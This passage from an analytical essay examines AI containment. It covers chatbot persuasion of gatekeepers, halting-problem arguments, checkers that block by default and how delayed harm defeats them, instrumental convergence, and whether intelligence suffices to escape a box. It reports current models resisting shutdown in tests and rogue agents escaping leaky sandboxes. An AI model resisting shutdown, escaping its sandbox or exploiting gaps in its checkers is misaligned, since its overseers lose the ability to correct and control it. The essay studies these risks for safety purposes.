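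Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that experiments built on open persuasion probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument. The record of AI in politics supports this. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to message voters, only 1.7% of whom replied. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also considers it harder to get people's attention than to win the argument.

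### From an opinion to an open box

This reassurance does not apply well to a gatekeeper, whose job is to pay attention. Someone who questions a contained system for hours each day is more like the people who had the open conversation than a voter who ignores a text message. The covert result is more relevant to staff who use the system for routine work. In their case it is mildly encouraging, although it covers only one policy and eight weeks.

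In other respects, a trained guard should be harder to persuade than a survey participant, because a guard has a duty to refuse, perhaps a career to lose, and a warning about what the system may attempt. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that, on 60 British policy issues where AI had already proved persuasive, telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on every issue by an estimated 2 points or more. A simple label made little difference.

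An average shift in opinion is also weak evidence about whether a guard would release the system. Suppose a guard's support for opening the box is 5 out of 100. A shift of 13 points, about what the AI achieved in the policy experiments, would raise it to 18, and the guard would still keep the box shut. But some people shift much more than the average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. Opposing a policy in a paid survey is a much weaker commitment than a guard's, so the 48% figure does not predict how many guards would give way.

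The effects also fade. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new decision to donate was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading matters in politics, where people have time to change their minds before they vote, but it offers little protection here because a gatekeeper has to stay persuaded only long enough to plug in a cable. SoundLogic, asked some time after the game, no longer stood by the decision to let Tuxedage out.

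This fading would help more if the guard had to wait between the conversation and the decision, particularly if somebody else briefed the guard in the meantime. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,996 Americans talked with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and participants found the models that promoted it more informative than those that debunked it. A later correction reversed the increase in belief. The correction worked because the researchers knew which claims were false, but a developer may not know whether a system's account of its own aims is false.

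None of these experiments tested a trained guard against a system that was trying to get out. Even a guard who nearly always refused might not be enough. If one conversation in a thousand ended in release, a trial of a hundred would probably show no failures, but the chance of at least one release over a thousand would be about 63%. Requiring two guards to agree to a release would reduce that to about 0.1% if they judged independently. If both relied on the same misleading test report, though, they would tend to fail together, so the second guard would add little.

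## Does computability theory prove that containment is impossible?

A developer worried about persuasion could have a program, rather than people, decide whether to run a contained system. The program would read the system's code, work out whether running it would harm anyone, and allow or block the run. Flattery and persistence would not affect it. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no program can do this correctly for every system it might have to check, and concluded that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. The proof is sound, but the conclusion depends on assumptions that the proof does not establish.

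### The halting problem

Some programs stop, such as one that counts down from ten and then quits, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number. With longer programs it can be hard to tell which will happen, and watching one run gives an answer only if it stops. A program that is still running after a year might stop the next day or never.

The halting problem is to work out, from a program's code and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. A modern version of the proof follows.

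1. Suppose somebody has written Halts(P, x), which always answers correctly whether program P stops on input x.
2. Use it to write another program, Contrary(P), which runs Halts(P, P) to find out whether P stops when its input is its own code. If the answer is yes, Contrary loops forever. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.
3. Now run Contrary on its own code. If Halts answers that it will stop, it loops forever. If Halts answers that it will loop forever, it stops.

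Halts is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. The proof assumes nothing about how Halts works, so a better method or a faster computer would not help. A superintelligent checker would not help either. Fox argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) that no physical device, however intelligent, can compute anything that an ordinary computer could not compute with enough time and memory.

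### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues generously assume that the box holds perfectly while experts test the system inside, and that harm has been precisely defined in a programming language. Their theorem is about whether the experts could then work out what is safe to let out, not whether the system could break out.

The proof divides containment between two functions. Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running program R on input D would harm people, and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D) blocks the run if Harm returns TRUE and allows it if Harm returns FALSE. The proof shows that nobody can write a Harm function that gives the right answer for every program and input.

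1. Take any program T and any input I. Write HaltHarm(T, I), which runs T on I and then, if T finishes, carries out an action that harms people.
2. T has no contact with the outside world while it runs, so it harms nobody. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T stops on I, and does none if T runs forever.
3. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. An answer of TRUE means that T stops on I, and FALSE means that it never does.
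4. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Even a very short program can be hard to judge. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The program checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and does harm only if it reaches a counterexample, so it is harmless only if the conjecture is true. Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture, and no counterexample exists below 4 × 10^18. Pérez-Acle tested the program for up to a million steps, which covered every even number up to 2,000,004, and it passed every time. A similar program for the false claim that every square is below one million failed at step 1,001, so the test does catch harm that comes early enough.

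A checker that could always classify such programs would settle open problems in mathematics. But the undecidability of the general problem doesn't rule out a proof about any particular program. For example, a similar program could search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, which is equivalent to an inequality that a computer can check for one whole number at a time. Nobody knew whether that program was harmless until a proof of the hypothesis in November 2026 showed that it was.

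### What the proof needs from superintelligence

Neither HaltHarm nor the Goldbach program is intelligent. To connect the theorem to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, that the state of the world may supply it with any program and input, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. Such a machine could end up running HaltHarm, so predicting its behaviour in every situation would again require solving the halting problem.

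An ordinary laptop connected to anything dangerous meets the same conditions, apart from its limited memory. If the argument showed that nobody could contain a superintelligence, it would also show that nobody could contain the laptop, yet people can do that by unplugging it from the network. Alfonseca and colleagues nearly make this point when they note that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day with good reason for confidence. They doubt that such confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, partly because machines that learn are harder to predict. They may well be right, but they acknowledge that computability theory cannot settle the question.

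Pérez-Acle extends the proof to other rules a keeper might want to enforce. The table shows what a checker with unlimited time could establish about programs in general.

| Rule | Can it eventually catch every violation? | Can it eventually clear every program that complies? |
|---|---|---|
| Never take a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
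| Any of these, over a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes, but it may take about as long as running the program |

The result about secrets matters for containment because a box is supposed to prevent leaks. A checker could look for leaks by running the program once with each possible secret and comparing what it publishes. If one run has published less than another, that run may have finished, in which case the difference would reveal the secret, or it may only be slower. The checker cannot always determine which, however long it waits.

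### Rice's theorem and recognising superintelligence

Henry Gordon Rice generalised Turing's result in 1953. He proved that if some programs have a particular property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no single program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. One example is whether a program stops on exactly the same inputs as a given other program. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as its length, which anybody can measure.

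Alfonseca and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to superintelligence and infer that people might not know when a superintelligent machine has arrived. Fox objects that intelligence depends partly on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year over each reply, people would have thought it less intelligent, however good the replies were. A fast program and a slow one can have identical inputs and outputs, so if only the fast one counts as intelligent, the theorem does not apply.

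Fox raises a similar objection about containment. A machine might write a secret into its memory, erase it, and then give the same answer as a machine that never wrote it down. Someone watching the memory would learn the secret, so containment also depends on more than inputs and outputs. Fox concludes only that Rice's theorem does not settle either question, and still suspects that containment is undecidable.

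These objections undermine the use of Rice's theorem, but they don't affect the proof about harm, which uses HaltHarm instead. The claim about recognising superintelligence also matters little in practice, because undecidability doesn't prevent people from testing a machine's intelligence with hard problems. Solving enough of them would be strong evidence, though failing would prove little, since the machine might be able to do more than it showed.

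The paper's example of how hard such questions become is out of date. A busy beaver is a very simple computer that starts with a blank tape and writes as many symbols as any machine with the same number of internal states can write before stopping. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, mathematicians had identified the busy beavers only for machines with fewer than five states. The best five-state machine known, from 1989, wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 others might still have beaten it, because nobody had proved that they never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge produced a computer-checked proof that the 1989 machine is a five-state busy beaver.

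This does not contradict the theorem. As Alfonseca and colleagues point out, people may be able to find the answer for any given number of states, but the methods must become more complex without limit as the number grows. The collaboration solved the five-state case without a general method, by developing techniques that settled large groups of machines and then proving the remaining cases individually.

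### Arbitrary programs and chosen ones

The published paper drew wide press coverage, much of which presented it as proof that nobody can design complex AI without unintended consequences. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk soon replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They accept the mathematics but argue that it applies to arbitrary programs, whereas engineers care about the particular program they are building. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is completely predictable.

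Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. CSER cites a verified operating system as one of the method's successes, and notes that engineers can write code in ways that make it easier to verify. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not work under such restrictions.

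Choosing a particular program is not enough if that program can run others. A web browser, for example, runs whatever code a web page sends it, and no checker could predict what every possible page would make it do. CSER therefore adds that engineers could design an AI system not to run arbitrary programs. The problems people want to solve are not arbitrary, and a system that ran programs at random would hardly count as superintelligent. Turing observed that a person with pencil, paper and enough discipline could also carry out any program. That doesn't make people unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for choosing the calculations they do.

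CSER is right about the scope of the theorem, but its reply is less reassuring about the AI that companies now build. AI agents routinely write and run new code. The models behind them learn their behaviour from large amounts of data, so engineers cannot simply write that behaviour in a form that is easy to verify. Engineers also cannot specify harm precisely. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed this problem away, but anyone trying to contain a real AI would face it before reaching the halting problem. CSER itself warns that complex programs can have consequences that nobody foresees in practice, and considers this a great potential source of risk. These practical difficulties may be severe, but the theorem does not show how severe they are.

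### Blocking whatever nobody can certify

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some control strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. By this definition, burying a computer in concrete does not contain it, because the concrete blocks harmless actions too.

The theorem depends on this requirement that the keepers allow every harmless program. A checker can avoid the problem by blocking every program it cannot prove safe. It will never approve a harmful program, provided its definition of harm is right and it has no bugs, but it will block some safe ones. Pérez-Acle gives a working example in eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. Its verifier admits only programs it can prove safe.

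A checker like this always blocks some harmless program. For any checker, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a proof of its own safety that the checker would accept, and does harm if it finds one. A checker that makes no mistakes can never accept such a proof, because the program would then do harm. The search therefore goes on forever, and the program is harmless but permanently blocked. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers, and each was less than 1,000 characters longer than its checker. A more elaborate checker can approve more programs, but it will always have to block some safe program not much longer than itself.

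Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a simple programming language. Methods that gave a verdict only when it could be proved classified 98.2% of the programs as safe or unsafe, with no errors. Cruder methods do worse as programs grow. In a separate test on tiny machines, a rule that rejected any machine with a harmful action anywhere in it accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

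A hostile superintelligence might write such programs on purpose, so these percentages are a poor guide to how it would behave. But a checker that blocks by default would block a program that is hard to judge, so the superintelligence would gain nothing by submitting one. It would do better to look for a bug in the checker or a harmful action that the definition missed.

The remaining drawback of a checker that blocks by default is that it makes the system less useful, much as limiting an oracle to a few permitted answers does. The loss may be small when the system submits short programs whose effects people can define exactly. But nobody can write down a proof that medical or political advice is safe, so the checker would block almost all of it.

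### Finite machines and small error rates

Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2^m possible states. If it receives no new input and runs for 2^m steps without doing harm, it must have returned to an earlier state. From then on it will repeat itself, so it will never do harm. In principle, people could find out whether any real machine will ever do harm by waiting long enough. But 300 bits allow about 2 × 10^90 states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a phone has billions of bits.

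No checker can always predict a program's behavior correctly in much less time than the program takes to run. Pérez-Acle proves this with a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker answers well within the program's time limit, its answer is wrong, so a checker that is always right must sometimes take about as long as the limit. Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, each against a program designed to defeat it. Only the checker that simulated the program for the full time was right. In the worst case, then, a perfect check in advance takes about as much work as running the program in a sandbox and stopping it when it attempts something forbidden. Sandboxing works only if the program cannot escape.

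Melo and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers should restrict AI to designs that are guaranteed to stop, which people could in principle check exhaustively. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this would cover one fixed system but not everything it might become by rewriting itself. No algorithm can determine, for every system that is safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita adds that having a second AI supervise the first would not solve the problem, because a supervisor capable of auditing a general AI would be a general AI that also needed auditing.

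This is Rice's theorem again, applied to changes in programs, and developers can avoid it in the same way. They could check each new version and reject any change they could not certify. That might slow or stop a system's self-improvement, which a competitor might not accept, but the result would not rule out containment for a developer who accepted this limit.

Alfonseca and colleagues also allow for approximate methods. They write that, in the best case, people would have to accept an arbitrarily small but positive error rate when judging whether a machine is harmful. An error rate is an average over many programs. A checker that made random choices could not be right even two-thirds of the time on every program because, as Pérez-Acle notes, anyone who had a checker that reliable could use it to build one that was always right, which is impossible.

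A checker that always gives a verdict can have a low average error rate and still be unreliable on particular programs. Pérez-Acle ran a simple test on 2.2 million random programs, and when it ran for at least 128 steps on each one, it missed none of the programs known to be harmful. But anybody who knew how long the test ran could defeat it by delaying the harm, and that weakness would matter more than the average error rate to somebody containing a hostile system.

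### Limits on explaining, predicting and verifying

Yampolskiy argues more broadly that nobody could fully control a superintelligence. *On Controllability of AI* focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to that would also cover easier cases. He argues that partial safety is not enough when human survival is at stake. He puts the burden of proof on people who think control is possible, since computer scientists normally check that a problem has a solution before committing resources to it.

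Yampolskiy illustrates different kinds of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it waits for a safe place to pull over. An aligned car might guess that the passenger needs a toilet and drive to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the car might, without being asked, take the passenger to the gym because exercise would be good for them. People who keep control can give foolish or malicious orders, but a machine that overrides those orders takes control away from them. Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot have both complete safety and complete control. This conflict is real, but it also exists between passengers and human drivers, and it does not show that people would be unable to stop the car.

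*Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), by Yampolskiy and the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt, gives a more direct argument. To control a superintelligence, people would need to explain its choices, predict them, and verify the explanations and predictions. Nobody can fully explain the choices of current AI systems, and anyone who could predict a superintelligence's choices would have to be about as intelligent as it was. Without reliable explanations and predictions, people could not verify their beliefs about its plans and would have at best probabilistic confidence in them, which Hunt and Yampolskiy consider unacceptable given such high stakes.

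Unlike the proof about HaltHarm, this argument is about the kinds of system that companies might build, and it covers alignment as well as containment. OpenAI announced in 2023 that it would devote 20% of its computing power to solving alignment within four years, and Hunt and Yampolskiy replied that the effort could not succeed. If they are right, step 6 of the argument for putting safety first is doubtful, because early research would never produce the necessary measures. The sensible response would then be not to build the system at all.

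But none of these three limits is a theorem. People's inability to explain current systems may reflect their current methods. Prediction does not always require equal intelligence. A beginner cannot predict a chess program's next move but can predict that the program will win, and can be sure that every move will be legal if separate software rejects illegal ones. People also verified Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis without being able to predict or explain how it would reach the result. These examples depend on exact rules, which nobody has for harm in the wider world. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect control to be difficult, but does not prove it impossible.

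The case against relying on probabilistic confidence also depends on how the risk changes over time. Hunt and Yampolskiy want control to last for as long as humanity might, which could be billions of years. Over that time, even a small constant risk would make disaster almost certain. But if the annual risk started at 0.1% and halved every year, the total risk would never exceed about 0.2%. Neither computability theory nor the difference in intelligence between humans and AI determines which of these patterns is more realistic.

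The theorem still rules out any method that sorts every possible AI system into harmful and harmless, never makes a mistake and always reaches a verdict. But if a company claimed to have contained one particular system, using a stated definition of harm and blocking anything doubtful, the theorem would not show whether the claim was true. People would have to examine that system and its box to find out.

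## Would a more intelligent system try to escape, and would intelligence be enough?

Anyone examining a particular system and its box would need to find out whether the system would try to leave and whether it could. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun complained that people confuse these two questions because intelligence was the key to dominance among our primate ancestors. Defenders of the containment argument can accept this criticism, since they argue for motive and ability separately.

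### Why a machine might resist shutdown

In a leading version of the argument about motive, Bostrom (2012) says that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them (quoted in Thorstad, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026). Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists five such things: self-preservation, keeping one's current goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even a system that only wanted to calculate digits of pi would benefit from having more computers and from not being switched off.

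The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated this with a robot that fetches coffee, in an online argument with LeCun and others reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The robot gets a reward only for delivering the coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If there is a 1% chance that the person will switch it off, pressing the button raises the chance of delivery from 99% to 100%. Since nothing else counts, the robot's best strategy is to press the button.

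Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in 2021. In their example, an agent can enter one of two rooms, each with several places to go next, or shut down permanently. The agent assigns a value to each place and to being shut down. Across all the ways of rearranging any such set of values, entering a room is the best choice at least as often as shutting down, roughly because there are more places in the rooms that could have the highest value. In this sense, an agent does better under most goals by keeping its options open.

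### LeCun's objection

Zador and LeCun argued that natural selection gave animals their survival instinct. AI systems did not evolve that way, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Even in nature, intelligence doesn't always come with a drive to dominate. Orangutans are clever, but they live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects machines to inherit human ambitions, but it doesn't fully answer Russell, whose robot has no instincts either. LeCun answered Russell more directly in the online debate, writing that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. He argued that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that they could add new terms to the objective when they noticed bad behaviour. He compared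 Russell's worry to a warning that cars without brakes would kill people.

LeCun therefore accepted that a machine with a badly specified objective could be dangerous, but denied that competent people would build one. Russell replied with LeCun's own example, that Facebook, where LeCun then worked, had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier. Russell took this as evidence that a capable company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective, while LeCun thought it showed that people notice such mistakes and fix them. The example does not settle what would happen if a system had reason to prevent the fix.

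LeCun's safeguards are a form of alignment. Containment is useful mainly when those safeguards have failed without anyone noticing, so confidence in them does little to help predict how a contained system would behave then.

LeCun has not changed his mind. He told Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (2026) that machines will one day match humans in every domain, but that people will still be their boss. Forlini interviewed him after the year's incidents with rogue AI agents for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he blamed those incidents on leaky sandboxes, which explains how an agent could get out but not why it did.

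### From a reason to an attempt

Thorstad objects that an agent may not pursue something even if it would help achieve the agent's goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues similarly in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that a person asked for a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating the world's resources to prevent interference.

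Turner's theorem does not fill this gap. Thorstad describes an agent that values shutdown at 3 and nothing else above 2. It will shut down, even though most rearrangements of its values would produce an agent that didn't. Thorstad also imagines replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep forever. If Dreamland offers more options than the rooms, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Either developers could neutralise dangerous agents by giving them access to Dreamland, or counting options is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

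Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its off button. Under six assumptions, the agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed. One assumption is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. The dog's preference depends on whether someone has asked, and a machine's preferences might too.

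All these replies require the system to care enough about other things. Thorstad thinks this is plausible for language models because they understand morality well. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. But a model may know the right answer without acting on it, and a deceptive system trying to get released would give the same answer. Thorstad grants that such deception would make bad goals hard to detect.

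Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, complains in *review of debate on instrumental convergence* that nobody in the 2019 debate realised they should have been arguing about probabilities. They needed to ask how likely power-seeking is to be the best strategy for the goals a system might have, or how likely training is to produce a system that seeks power, but nobody offered an estimate.

### How many systems would have to try

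Thorstad's objections seriously weaken the claim that nearly every advanced system would try to seize power. But Step 4 requires only that some would have reason to escape, and Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking, Thorstad's main target, is also about "some such" systems. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who holds that we should not consider an agent with randomly chosen desires more likely than not to act to preserve itself. This undermines any general law of self-preservation, but containment would still be justified even if as many as half of these systems would try to escape.

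The number of systems also matters. Suppose each system has a 1% chance of trying to escape, independently of the others. Among 200 such systems, the chance that at least one would try is about 87%. But if many of the systems are copies of a few models, they would tend to behave alike, so there might be no attempts at all or a great many at once.

An escape also requires a much weaker motive than a takeover. Thorstad asks whether a system would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to achieve its goals, and few goals seem to require that. But a system might leave its sandbox just to get a file it needs. In tests, some current models have resisted shutdown simply to finish a list of maths problems, though clearer instructions mostly prevented this. Whether such a small motive could lead to disaster depends on what the system does next and whether people can stop it.

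The motive for an escape may also come from people. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the 2019 debate, wondered how anyone could guarantee that nobody would release a dangerous system out of stupidity or greed. In his reply to critics, Chalmers similarly thought that somebody would probably produce an unconfined AI+ sooner or later. He believed it would be better if the first unconfined one were benign, so he doubted Yampolskiy's rule that nobody should ever release an AI.

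But if only some systems try to escape, the rest might help guard them. LeCun argued that, with similar computing power, a machine designed solely to neutralise a rogue one would win every time, because specialised machines beat general ones. This is true in chess, but a guard has to anticipate whatever a general system might think of, which is hardly a specialised task. Bengio pointed out that the guard machines' aims might also be wrong.

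### A human-level prisoner and a superhuman one

A contained system at human level resembles a clever prisoner in most respects. It could think of the plans a skilled person could, and a guard who saw one of them could understand it. Its main advantages over a human prisoner are that it can run faster and be copied. If developers ran a hundred copies at fifty times human speed, they would do about fourteen years of one person's thinking every day.

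Those advantages are considerable, but the keepers provide them. A contained system runs on its keepers' hardware, so they decide how fast it runs and how many copies exist, and they can first use other copies to look for flaws in the box. A human-level system would control its own speed and number of copies only after it escaped. The argument that nobody could contain such a system therefore relies heavily on the keepers being careless or running it at full speed to make money.

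Chalmers thought that speed and numbers alone might produce something close to superintelligence. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He judged that it would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs.

A system with better ideas, and not just faster ones, poses a different problem because guards can check only for flaws they can conceive of. A jailer in 1850 who wanted to stop a prisoner from communicating would have read the letters and searched the visitors, but would not have looked for a radio. Similarly, a superhuman system might exploit some property of its hardware or its keepers that no security expert has thought to test. No list of precautions can rule this out, because the people who write the list can miss the same flaw.

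The jailer had no reason to fear radio, however, because no prisoner could have invented it in a cell. Inventing it took decades of laboratory experiments. The Manhattan Project likewise had to build factories and test its designs, which it could not have done in a second however fast its scientists thought. The argument that a superhuman system could escape is strongest where the system can find a flaw by thinking about what it already knows, or by running experiments that are quick and need few resources.

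### A mind without a body

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, one of the critics Chalmers replied to, doubted that a confined AI would be a capable mind. He thought intelligence depends on having a body and surroundings to act in, so a mind without either could not break out. He also thought that a system without values would improve more and more slowly, and that values need a rich environment to develop.

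The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo holds a current version of this view. Quanta Magazine contrasts it with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Di Paolo replies that a system cares about survival only if it has to maintain itself, as a living cell does. A chatbot's continued existence does not depend on what it writes. A machine that did have to maintain itself would put its own existence first, and might refuse work that could make it overheat.

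Chalmers answered Heylighen that if bodies and culture are crucial to intelligence, developers can build them in, either with robots or by simulating an environment. Developers have partly done this already. An AI agent that writes code, runs it and reads the error messages has an environment of a kind, which includes its sandbox. Di Paolo's argument does not refute Russell's robot example, because the robot disables the person to get the coffee and places no value on survival itself.

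Heylighen's objection holds for a system that isn't allowed to interact with anything. But such a system is close to the sealed machine dismissed as useless in step 2, and the surroundings that would make it more capable would also give it something to act on.

### Separating intelligence from knowledge and control

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives the most detailed argument that intelligence would not be enough to escape. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, defines intelligence as skill at picking correct hypotheses with a given amount of knowledge and computing. Knowledge is what a system can look up without running experiments or breaking into anything. Control is what its permissions, tools and physical access allow it to do.

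Luuk argues that Archimedes was probably as intelligent as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity because he lacked the next two thousand years of mathematics and measurements. An agent with control can have large effects without much intelligence, as when a ruler of ordinary ability inherits a powerful state and ruins it. Luuk writes an agent's real-world competence as IKC + KC + C, where I, K and C are scores from 0 to 1 for intelligence, knowledge and control. Every term includes C, so an agent with no control has no effect, however intelligent it is.

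Luuk offers the sum as an accounting device. Its form limits intelligence to at most a third of the total, because control appears in all three terms and intelligence in only one, which can never be larger than either of the others. The sum also leaves out the possibility that an intelligent system would escape, that is, use its intelligence to gain more control.

Luuk lists six conditions that together would be sufficient for a fast catastrophe, where fast means from minutes to a couple of weeks.

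1. Somebody creates a superintelligent agent.
2. The agent either has enough knowledge to cause a catastrophe already or lacks some of it.
3. If it lacks some, it acquires the rest fast.
4. It turns that knowledge into control over something capable of causing a catastrophe, also fast.
5. With enough knowledge and control, it can reliably bring the catastrophe about.
6. It uses this ability destructively, and soon.

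A box is meant to prevent the fourth condition, and alignment the sixth. Luuk mostly disputes the third condition. New knowledge about the physical world comes from experiments, and experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but physicists did not detect it until 2012. A new drug needs years of trials. Luuk acknowledges that a catastrophe could also happen in other ways, such as slowly or by accident.

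### How much faster a better chooser is

Luuk then works out how much time intelligence could save. An agent faces a pool of untested hypotheses, and a fraction r of them would prove productive. With probability b the agent picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of making a productive choice is therefore b + (1 − b)r. If a more intelligent agent has b1 and a less intelligent one has b2, the first finds productive hypotheses faster by a factor of

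M = [b1 + (1 − b1)r] / [b2 + (1 − b2)r].

Suppose b1 is 0.9, b2 is 0.1 and one hypothesis in ten is productive. The better agent succeeds 91% of the time and the other 19%, so M is about 4.8. If half the hypotheses are productive, M falls to 1.7, because even a random guess often works. As r, the share of productive hypotheses, approaches zero, M rises towards b1/b2, which is 9, but can't exceed it however difficult the problem is.

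Luuk tested this in a simulation with 100 real hypotheses, some of which an agent could test only after confirming others. In the digital and physical settings, the agent knew 10% of them at the start and faced nine worthless hypotheses for every real one. A digital test took 1 unit of time and a physical test took 100. In some runs, Luuk added authorisation barriers, which represent safeguards such as approval by several people. These made ten key hypotheses take twenty times as long to test in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one. The table gives the average time, over 100 runs, that agents needed to make all the gains open to them.

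| Setting | Ordinary agent (b = 0.1) | Superintelligent agent (b = 0.9) | Perfect chooser (b = 1) | Superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with barriers | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 times |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with barriers | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 times |

Barriers in the digital setting slowed the superintelligent agent almost fivefold and the ordinary one by about 60%. The ordinary agent already spent most of its time on worthless hypotheses, so a few long delays added proportionally less. Moving from digital to physical tests slowed even the superintelligent agent, which chose perfectly, about a hundredfold.

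Luuk argues that these results pose a problem for people who expect a sudden takeover. Intelligence gives a large advantage only when most hypotheses are worthless, but in the physical world, finding the good ones takes slow experiments. A system could therefore be nine times faster than its rivals and still need years.

### What the model leaves out

The hundredfold slowdown comes mostly from an assumption. Luuk set physical tests to take 100 times as long as digital ones, and a perfect chooser wastes almost no tests, so its total time had to rise about a hundredfold. The simulation illustrates the argument about experiments but provides no separate evidence for it.

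The figures for barriers can also overstate the gain in safety. Barriers cut the superintelligent agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, but it still finished in 51.5 units, sooner than the ordinary agent did without barriers. More importantly, the simulation treats barriers as delays that no agent can bypass. This rules out the possibility that a superintelligence would find a way around them, which is what people who doubt containment expect. The simulation also leaves out a real barrier's main strength, which is that the people in charge can refuse.

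The ceiling of 9 depends on the choice of 0.1 for the ordinary agent. When Luuk compared the superintelligent agent with one that chose almost entirely at random, the ceiling rose to 1,000, and the measured advantage in the digital setting was 77 times, or 18 times with barriers. If people cannot conceive of a particular flaw, they have no chance of deliberately picking it out, so b2 is zero and M grows without limit as r shrinks.

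Intelligence in the model also means choosing among hypotheses that are already on the list. All the agents eventually make about the same discoveries, and the more intelligent ones only make them sooner. That may fairly describe a human-level system that runs fast, but not a system as far above people as people are above mice. A mouse given a thousand times as long would still not learn to pick a lock. Luuk acknowledges that real intelligence includes abstraction and planning ahead, and that better instruments could make later tests much faster. The reply is that somebody would have to test the new instruments too, which takes time, though perhaps only once.

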